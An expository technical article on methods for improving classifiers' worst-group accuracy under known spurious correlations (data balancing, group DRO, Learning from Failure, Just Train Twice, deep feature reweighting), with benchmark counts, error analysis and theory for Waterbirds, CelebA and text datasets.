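# Training classifiers for worst-group accuracy when the spurious feature is known: data balancing, group DRO, Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting

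## Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A classifier learns from labeled training examples to assign a label to an input, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training set that ties the label to a property of the input that does not determine it. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, but the background does not determine the species. A classifier that relies on it will score well on any collection where most waterbirds are photographed on water, but it will tend to mislabel a duck on a lawn.

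The misleading property (here the background) is the spurious attribute, and the property that determines the label (the bird itself) is the core feature. Several training methods raise accuracy on cases like the duck on a lawn if the spurious attribute is known in advance. Researchers mostly compare these methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing birds from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another. A second common test uses CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and the person's sex as the spurious attribute. Blond men are rare in this dataset.

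### Groups, and a rule that uses only the background

A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. These are the majority groups, in which the correlation holds. The minority groups, in which it fails, are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Anyone checking these figures should know that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, print the same four sizes in an order that does not match their group names.)

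A rule that ignores the bird and outputs "waterbird" over water and "landbird" over land is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240. That average would look respectable for a finished classifier.

Average accuracy can hide low accuracy on a small group because it weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. A classifier could misclassify all 56 of them, get everything else right, and have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

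The usual remedy is to measure each group separately and report the lowest figure. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the worst-group error of a classifier $f_\theta$ as

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \;\big|\; g\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is its true label and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its expected value within a group is that group's error rate. The maximum over groups is the worst group's error rate, and worst-group accuracy is one minus that rate. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

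Rare labels and spurious attributes can both lower worst-group accuracy, and Waterbirds has both, so a low score alone does not show which is responsible. A rule that outputs "landbird" for every image ignores the background, but it also gets 0% worst-group accuracy because it misclassifies every waterbird. Its average accuracy on the training images would be 76.8%.

### How ordinary training comes to rely on the background

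Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\text{average loss}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, which grows as the prediction for that example gets worse. Groups do not appear in the formula. In Waterbirds, 4,555 of the 4,795 terms come from images where the background matches the bird, so parameters that respond to the background greatly reduce the sum.

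A spurious correlation should do little harm if the intended feature is as easy to learn as the spurious one. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning from Failure* with handwritten digits, coloured so that each digit nearly always had its own colour. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% accuracy on an evaluation set without the correlation, against 96.4% for a network whose training data also lacked it. When they trained networks to name the colour instead, with the digit as the spurious attribute, the corresponding accuracies were 99.97% and 100%. They attribute the difference between the two tasks to colour being easier to learn than shape.

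This reasoning is somewhat circular, since they infer which attribute is "easier" from the damage it does. The training losses give more independent support. Where the correlation did harm, the loss on examples that fit it fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on examples that break it rose before it fell.

Training error on the minority groups does eventually fall, because the networks in this literature are overparameterised, meaning they are large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM until it classified 100% of the training images correctly in every group, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. On CelebA the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The network had fitted the minority images without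 learning a rule that worked on new ones, and this problem could not be detected from its training accuracy.

An obvious response is regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training set so closely. Two common forms are a weight penalty and early stopping. A weight penalty adds a term $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameter values, and a larger $\lambda$ discourages them more strongly. Early stopping ends training before the network fits the training set perfectly. Researchers usually choose the stopping point using validation data (examples held out from training for decisions of this kind).

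With ERM, stronger regularisation and early stopping both lowered worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on Waterbirds from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy stayed at 95.7%. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. A constrained network has to get some training examples wrong, and the average loss rises least if those are the few in the minority groups. Regularisation helps a great deal, but only when combined with an objective that protects the small groups.

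Theory agrees, at least for a much simpler model. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression on inputs with a core part and a spurious part, where the label depends only on the core part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label. For example, if a truck replaces a boat in front of a blue background and the output still leans towards "boat", the model must be relying on the background.

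With no penalty and enough data to determine the solution, this reliance is zero on average, but adding a penalty makes it nonzero. They prove that the $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still growing with $\lambda$. Tuning the penalty for ordinary test performance therefore produces a model that uses the background, because the background helps prediction on data like the training data. The proof assumes Gaussian data and a linear model, so it does not cover a network like ResNet-50, though their experiments on coloured digits and small photographs agree with it.

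Pretraining is also part of the standard set-up. Researchers rarely start from random parameters. They take a network already trained to classify a large general collection, usually ImageNet for photographs, and continue training it on the task at hand. Kirichenko and colleagues do this on Waterbirds and CelebA, as does most of the work they compare against. This matters when interpreting the results, because the network has already been trained on many images of objects and scenes before training on Waterbirds begins.

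### Two failures in X-ray classification

Waterbirds is artificial, but similar correlations occur in real data, and the best-known case involves chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The hospital was therefore correlated with the diagnosis, as water backgrounds are with waterbirds.

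They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing). Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new pooled images, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not in its training data. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so a good part of the 0.931 evidently came from separating the hospitals.

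The study's most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues set the pneumonia rates themselves. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new images from those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.552 to 0.730 around the 0.641. Still, the two scores moved in opposite directions, as expected if the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

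Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia network, to identify the hospital an image came from. It responded strongly to the hospital-specific metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. It was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images, and most regions of an image were enough for it even without the token. The study did not show directly that the pneumonia network used the token, but later accounts tend to overstate the finding. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, cite the study for networks that relied on the tokens to recognise pneumonia.

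DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) later tested this directly on COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the marker, and the shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Their models also lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

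In that training set, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another, a design that DeGrave and colleagues copied from published COVID-19 detectors. The minority groups were therefore empty. Balancing and reweighting can't help with a training set like that, since it has no counterexamples to weight. The methods for known spurious attributes need at least a few minority-group examples from somewhere.

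### What it means to know the spurious feature

The spurious feature is known if someone can name it and its value has been recorded for some examples. An example's group label combines this recorded value with its ordinary class label. The classifier never receives group labels at test time. For example, a new photograph comes with no label for its background.

Identifying the attribute can be the harder part. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its inpatient ones with 100% accuracy. The emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, and the archive stored their images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Recording the attribute also takes labour. Liu and colleagues point out that to train a toxic-comment filter that does not penalise mentions of particular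 demographic groups, annotators have to mark every identity that each comment mentions.

The five main methods differ in how many of these records they need and how they use them. Group balancing discards examples from the large groups or gives more weight to examples from the small ones. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, giving more weight in the second to examples on which the first has a high loss. Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes an ordinary ERM network and refits only its last layer on a small set with groups of equal size.

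| Method | Group labels on the training set | Group labels on held-out data | Use of the held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | Yes | Yes | Tuning |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Tuning |
| Learning from Failure | No | Yes | Tuning only |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | Tuning only |
| DFR | No | Yes | Fitting the last layer, and tuning |

The table lists what each method requires as researchers usually run it on the benchmarks. Descriptions of Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice often leave out the third column and present both as needing no group labels, partly because of how the original papers describe the methods. Nam and colleagues mark their method in their results as using no supervision on the bias, and say that it requires only a yes-or-no judgement about whether the bias in the data behaves like the ones they studied. Liu and colleagues are more careful. Their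 subtitle says only that their method works without *training* group information, and their abstract mentions the labelled validation set. They tuned both methods on such a set and found that worst-group accuracy fell sharply when they tuned for average accuracy instead. They also acknowledge that someone still has to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups.

Like Just Train Twice, DFR needs no group labels on the training set, but it makes heavier use of the held-out group labels because it uses them to fit the final classifier. Comparing only training labels would misleadingly treat the two methods' label requirements as equal. Kirichenko and colleagues note this difference in their results and defend it. They argue that nearly every method in the field already uses group-labelled data for tuning, so a practitioner who has such data should use it to fit a better model.

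## Waterbirds and CelebA: groups, counts and measurement error

Waterbirds is built from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs, each with a species label and a mask marking the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, puffins, terns and six other kinds) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes, mergansers and a few more) as waterbirds, and every other species as landbirds. They then used the masks to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of photographs of locations. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

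In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on a water background and 95% of the landbirds are on a land background. Because the dataset is artificial, anyone can change that percentage with the released code. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same network with ERM on three versions. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when half the birds of each kind matched their background, 73.8% at the usual 95%, and 38.4% when every training bird matched. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the training images in all three versions, so the rarity of the label can't explain the drop in accuracy.

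### Hair colour and sex in CelebA

CelebA holds about 200,000 celebrity portraits from the internet, each labelled with 40 attributes. Paid adult participants did the labelling, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). Sagawa and colleagues used the attribute "Blond_Hair" as the label and "Male" as the spurious attribute, and kept the official training, validation and test splits. They call the non-blond class "dark", though it includes everyone without the blond tag.

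Sex is a much weaker clue to hair colour than the background is to the bird. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Since most people of either sex are not blond, the best guess from sex alone is "non-blond" for everybody, which is right for 85.1% of the training images. Guessing "blond" for women and "non-blond" for men is right for only 55.1%. Sex therefore helps a classifier only when combined with the hair itself, for instance when the colour is hard to judge.

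The other difference is that CelebA has only one very small group, blond men, while Waterbirds has two. CelebA's non-blond people divide almost evenly between women and men. *HSFM* (2026) describes a more symmetrical variant, CelebA\*, with 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men and 100 each of blond men and non-blond women.

### The counts, and three misprints

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
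|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| **Waterbirds, total** | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| **CelebA, total** | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

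Several published versions of the Waterbirds counts contain errors. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) swaps the two bird classes in a table, listing the 56 images as landbirds on water and the 3,498 as waterbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues' misordered list gives the same wrong counts.

The main text of the group DRO paper reveals this mistake, because Sagawa and colleagues identify the 56 images there as waterbirds on land. The 95% rule in the appendix doesn't reveal it, because the rule holds just as well with the names swapped. Only the group names are wrong, so the mistake shouldn't affect anyone's worst-group accuracy.

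*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) has the most complete table of group counts, and it names the groups correctly. However, it lists 2,225 test landbirds on each background instead of 2,255. Its test groups therefore add up to 5,734 images, while *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 5,794. The table in *ExMap* (2024) has 2,255 and the right total.

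### Average accuracy on a balanced test set

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, half the images of each kind of bird have a water background and half have a land background. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they chose the backgrounds themselves. They could not produce more images of blond men for CelebA, where blond men make up about 0.9% of each of the training, validation and test sets.

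The backgrounds in the validation and test sets were balanced so that accuracy on the small groups could be measured precisely. If the test set had kept the 95% rule, it would contain about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. The validation set would contain about 13, and a single mistake would change that group's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points.

The balanced test set complicates the average, though. The rule that looks only at the background is right on 95.0% of the training images but on exactly half of the test images. A plain average over the test set therefore no longer estimates accuracy on data like the training data. To recover that estimate, Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy in each group and weight it by the group's share of the training set:

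$$\text{average} = 0.730\,a_{\text{landbird, land}} + 0.038\,a_{\text{landbird, water}} + 0.012\,a_{\text{waterbird, land}} + 0.220\,a_{\text{waterbird, water}}$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of each majority group and 70% of each minority group. Its reweighted average is 97.5%, and its plain average over the test images is 84.5%. Average accuracies from two Waterbirds papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula. On CelebA the test proportions are close to the training proportions, so the plain average is sufficient.

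The balanced split makes the group accuracies more certain, and the reweighting undoes the split's effect on the average accuracy. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) mixes up these two steps by presenting the reweighting as a response to uncertain group accuracies.

The balanced validation set also makes Waterbirds easier than most real problems. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. In practice, people usually hold out a random part of their training data for validation, which would be as skewed as the rest. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this and expect tuning for worst-group accuracy to be noisier in that case. The balanced set most helps methods that fit parameters on the validation images, as DFR does, because those images include 599 minority-group examples, compared with 240 in the training set.

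### How precise is a worst-group score?

A worst-group score rests on one group's test images, and the group can be small. Sagawa and colleagues report 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, with standard errors of 1.1 and 2.3 points. Both errors follow from the group sizes. If a classifier has a true accuracy $p$ on a group, and the test set contains $n$ images drawn independently from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

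$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Waterbirds, with $n = 642$, and for CelebA, with $n = 180$, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.914 \times 0.086}{642}} = 0.011 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.889 \times 0.111}{180}} = 0.023$$

The match also shows that the worst group was one of the two waterbird groups on Waterbirds and blond men on CelebA. Each landbird group on Waterbirds has 2,255 test images, which would have given 0.6 points.

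A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 89.2% to 93.6% on Waterbirds and from 84.3% to 93.5% on CelebA. The CelebA estimate of 88.9% means that 160 of the 180 blond men are classified correctly, and each additional mistake would lower it by 0.56 points.

Two scores that each have an error give a difference with a larger one. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

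$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

When two methods both have worst-group accuracy near 90%, the gap between them must exceed about 3.3 points on Waterbirds, or 6.2 points on CelebA, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The next table applies the formula to some published comparisons, assuming that the worst group has 642 images on Waterbirds and 180 on CelebA. The first three rows use Sagawa and colleagues' scores, and the other four use scores from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of methods.

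| Comparison | Benchmark | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in test images | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO and ERM | Waterbirds | 91.4% and 63.7% | 178 | 12.6 |
| Group DRO and group reweighting | Waterbirds | 91.4% and 88.0% | 22 | 2.0 |
| Group DRO and group reweighting | CelebA | 88.9% and 83.3% | 10 | 1.5 |
| DFR and Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | 92.9% and 86.7% | 40 | 3.7 |
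| DFR and group DRO | Waterbirds | 92.9% and 91.4% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Group DRO and Just Train Twice | CelebA | 88.9% and 81.1% | 14 | 2.1 |
| Group DRO and DFR | CelebA | 88.9% and 88.3% | 1 | 0.2 |

The gains over ERM are clear, but the order of the best methods is uncertain. Kirichenko and colleagues describe DFR's result on Waterbirds as the best, but its lead over group DRO is only about ten images, or one standard error. On CelebA, the top four methods in their comparison score between 88.3% and 89.8%, a difference of fewer than three correctly classified blond men. Small refinements to a single method are just as hard to judge. When Sagawa and colleagues added a correction for group size to group DRO, its CelebA score rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, which is two more blond men classified correctly out of 180.

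Assuming independence probably overstates the sampling error of the difference. Two classifiers tested on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so part of the error cancels. Only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the comparison. If two equally good classifiers disagreed on 10 of the 180 blond men, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{10}/180$, or 1.8 points, and a gap of 3.5 points, about two standard errors, would be some evidence of a real difference. But this calculation needs the individual predictions, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

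The "±" in a results table often measures something other than this sampling error. Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.9 ± 0.2 for DFR on Waterbirds, while the formula gives 1.0 points. Their 0.2 is the spread over five training runs, all scored on the same test images, so it indicates how much the score would change if someone retrained the model, but not how much it would change with a new sample of birds.

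The spread between runs can also be the larger of the two. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran each configuration five times and got a standard deviation of 7.7 points for Just Train Twice on CelebA and 3.4 points for group DRO on Waterbirds. Their significance test, which covers only variation between runs, found no significant difference on either image benchmark among subsampling by group, reweighting by group and group DRO.

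CelebA\* is noisier still. It has 100 test images per group, so a score of 90% carries a standard error of 3 points.

### Wrong labels, disputed labels and pretrained networks

Some birds in Waterbirds are mislabelled. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found landbirds labelled as waterbirds, which they attributed to similar species names. They also found that some Places backgrounds already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They corrected the labels, manually removed the images with extra birds and released the corrected dataset. The original labels remain in use, and Hill and colleagues (2025) kept them while noting that some are wrong.

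The label errors affect worst-group accuracy more than they would affect average accuracy, because a landbird labelled as a waterbird counts towards one of the two waterbird groups, which are the small ones in the test set. A classifier that recognises the bird correctly loses a percentage point of accuracy in that group for every six or seven such images. The errors also encourage classifiers to rely on the background, which is the behaviour the benchmark is supposed to detect. In the training set, 95% of these mislabelled birds have a water background, so the background matches the wrong label and the bird does not.

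It's unclear how much the label errors lower worst-group accuracy. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 60% to 80.8% after their corrections, but the 60% comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who trained with different settings. On the original labels, Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% with ERM and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5%, so differences in training and tuning could account for the whole rise. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did rerun group DRO on the corrected data, and it scored 89.3%, no better than the 91.4% on the original data.

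In CelebA, "blond" has no sharp boundary, so labelling it means judging where dark blond ends and light brown begins in photographs with different lighting. The closest evidence comes from *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023), which relabelled facial hair, partly on CelebA images. Its annotators worked from detailed definitions with example images, but the paper still concludes that subjectivity can only be controlled, not eliminated. The paper did not relabel hair colour, so it gives no error rate for "blond".

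The test set has 180 blond men, so nine disputed labels would account for five percentage points of accuracy on that group. A subtler risk is that annotators may have tended to call the same shade blond on a woman and brown on a man. The person's sex would then carry real information about the label, and a classifier would lose accuracy by ignoring it, even though the benchmark is designed to reward that.

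A third weakness is that the usual network is pretrained on ImageNet, whose categories include many kinds of bird, so it can already tell birds apart. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 6.9% on Waterbirds when it started from random parameters, against 74.9% from the pretrained network. They also kept the pretrained network unchanged and fitted only a new last layer, using group-balanced validation images and none of the Waterbirds training set. This reached 88.7%, within sampling error of the 86.7% for Just Train Twice in the same comparison.

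A high score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method helps a network learn the core feature, because the network has largely learned it from ImageNet already. CelebA is a better test. With a new last layer, a network trained only on ImageNet reached 73.1% on CelebA, while one trained on CelebA from random parameters reached 85.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to their size, since the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are too few to learn good features from scratch.

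### Two text benchmarks

Most papers add two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. In the training set, 76.1% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the pairs without one. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. It has 886 test pairs, so group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on MultiNLI has a standard error of 1.4 points.

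In CivilComments, the classifier labels comments from online forums as toxic or not. The spurious attribute is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race. Some papers merge all the identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, which makes four groups. Others keep eight identities separate, which makes 16 groups that overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. Worst-group scores from the two groupings are not comparable. With the merged attribute, the smallest group has 12,731 training comments and 6,455 test comments, so a score of 70% on that group has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

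## Balancing the data by class or by group

The simplest remedy is to keep ERM and balance the data, either by discarding examples (subsampling) or by weighting them (reweighting). Both methods can balance the groups, but if the training set has no labels for the spurious attribute, they can balance only the classes. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues call the four combinations SUBY, SUBG, RWY and RWG, where Y stands for class and G for group.

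These are sensible baselines to run first because they add no settings to tune beyond those of ERM. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that the two group-balancing versions matched group DRO to within the variation between runs on three of the four benchmarks they tried.

### The four procedures

SUBY keeps every example of the smallest class and draws the same number at random from each of the other classes. It draws this sample once, before training starts. On Waterbirds, SUBY keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds.

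SUBG reduces every group to the size of the smallest one by discarding images. The smallest group in Waterbirds is the 56 waterbirds on land, so SUBG keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795. On CelebA it keeps 5,548 of 162,770 images (3.4%).

RWY keeps the whole training set and changes how the sampler fills each mini-batch, the small set of examples used for one parameter update. To choose each example, the sampler picks a class, with equal probability for every class, and then picks a random example from that class. RWG does the same with groups instead of classes. The sampler can pick an example more than once, and it repeatedly picks examples from rare classes or groups.

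Reweighting can also act on the loss, with the same effect on average. Each example's loss gets a weight equal to the inverse of its group's frequency:

$$\text{reweighted loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\hat{p}_{g_i}$ is the share of the training set that belongs to example $i$'s group. On Waterbirds the weight is about 86 (4,795/56) for a waterbird on land, 26 for a landbird on water, 4.5 for a waterbird on water and 1.4 for a landbird on land. The weights within each group add up to 4,795, so all four groups have the same influence on the total.

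Balancing the classes with SUBY or RWY leaves the spurious correlation in place. 95% of waterbirds are still on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier that uses only the background is still right 95% of the time. After SUBG or RWG, half of each kind of bird is on each background, so the background carries no information about the label.

On CelebA, class balancing makes sex a better predictor of hair colour. Guessing "blond" for women and "non-blond" for men is right for about 71% of a class-balanced sample, up from 55% in the original data. SUBY may still help the worst group, blond men, because they belong to the rare class and their share of the training data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

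### Why large models can ignore the weights

If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, each loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 86 changes little.

The argument can be made exact for a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the standard loss for classification. Let $m$ be an example's distance from the decision boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, and let $s$ be the length of the classifier's weight vector. When $sm$ is large, the example's loss is approximately $e^{-sm}$. Once the classifier gets every training example right, it can reduce all the losses at once by increasing $s$, so without a penalty $s$ keeps growing. Giving an example the weight $c$ turns its loss into

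$$c\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln c}{s}\right)}$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln c / s$. For $c = 86$, the shift is 0.45 when $s$ is 10 and 0.0045 when $s$ is 1,000. As $s$ grows, the shift goes to zero and the boundary converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples and is also where ERM without weights ends.

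Subsampling still works in this limit because it removes some of the examples nearest the boundary, which moves the boundary. Reweighting depends on regularisation, such as a weight penalty or early stopping, to keep $s$ finite.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) followed up the group DRO paper with *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, which tests how model size affects the accuracy of reweighted models. They trained a ten-layer ResNet on CelebA with the group-reweighted loss, at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network could not fit the training set but reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy on new images. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group accuracy below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher.

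For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed, passed its features through a varying number of random projections, and fitted a logistic regression with almost no penalty. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 projections. The best model that fitted the whole training set reached 57.6%, about the same as models of any size trained with ERM (around 56%), as the limit argument predicts.

With subsampling by group, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy. A wide network trained on a group-balanced subsample of 5,548 CelebA images reached 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best reweighted network. Their average accuracies were nearly equal, at 88.9% and 88.7%. If blond men were the worst group for both, the gap is 19 of the 180 blond men in the test set, or about 2.5 standard errors. A strong weight penalty restored much of the large reweighted models' worst-group accuracy, while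 the subsampled models did well at most settings of the penalty.

### The cost of memorising examples

The limit argument shows that the weights stop mattering, but it doesn't explain why the resulting classifier relies on the background. A large model could use the bird and still fit every image. To explain the preference, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model in which the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each $-1$ or $+1$, and the two agree in the majority groups. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

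$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

The noise features are unrelated to the label, but they let the classifier memorise training examples. When $N$ is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal. So adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the classifier's weights can correct the prediction for that example while barely changing the predictions for other examples, including new inputs.

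Every memorised example makes the weight vector longer. The maximum-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest weight vector that fits all the training examples with a margin of at least 1, so it tends to memorise few examples.

A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. One that uses the core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all $n$ examples, namely those where noise makes the core feature misleading or too weak. Sagawa and colleagues prove corresponding bounds on the squared length of the weights, with constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$:

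$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad\qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

When the minority groups are small enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature is shorter, and training prefers it.

Waterbirds can illustrate the count. Suppose that the bird's appearance alone gave the wrong answer for 16% of images, which is the core feature's error rate in the linear model when $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$. A rule that uses only the background or only the bird would then have to memorise about this many images:

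| Training data | Images | To memorise, background only | To memorise, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, with or without weights | 4,795 | 240 | 767 |
| SUBY | 2,226 | 112 | 356 |
| SUBG | 224 | 112 | 36 |

Only SUBG makes the bird's appearance misleading on fewer images than the background. Reweighting leaves both counts unchanged, and SUBY shrinks them in about the same proportion. This result depends on the assumption that the bird's appearance misleads on 16% of images. If it misled on fewer than 5%, it would mislead less often than the background even on the full set.

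The formal theorem covers a much more extreme case than Waterbirds, where the ratio of majority to minority examples is 19 to 1. If there are at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example and the spurious feature is almost free of noise, a sufficiently overparameterised model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Under similar conditions, a reweighted model without noise features misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group.

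Simulations support the mechanism in milder conditions. With 3,000 training examples and a ratio of 9 to 1, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while large models levelled off at around 45%. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, or replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, large models performed best. Increasing model size reduced worst-group accuracy more when the spurious feature was less noisy. They acknowledge that in real data a model may rely on the spurious feature for another reason, such as the core feature needing a more complex function.

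### Two other explanations

A toy example from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues shows that counting memorised examples isn't always enough. It has the same three kinds of feature, including 1,200 noise features, but a rule that used only the core feature would be wrong about once in $10^{11}$ examples. The spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so it disagrees with the label in about 10% of examples. A classifier could use the core feature and memorise nothing, yet ERM relied mainly on the spurious feature and memorised the exceptions.

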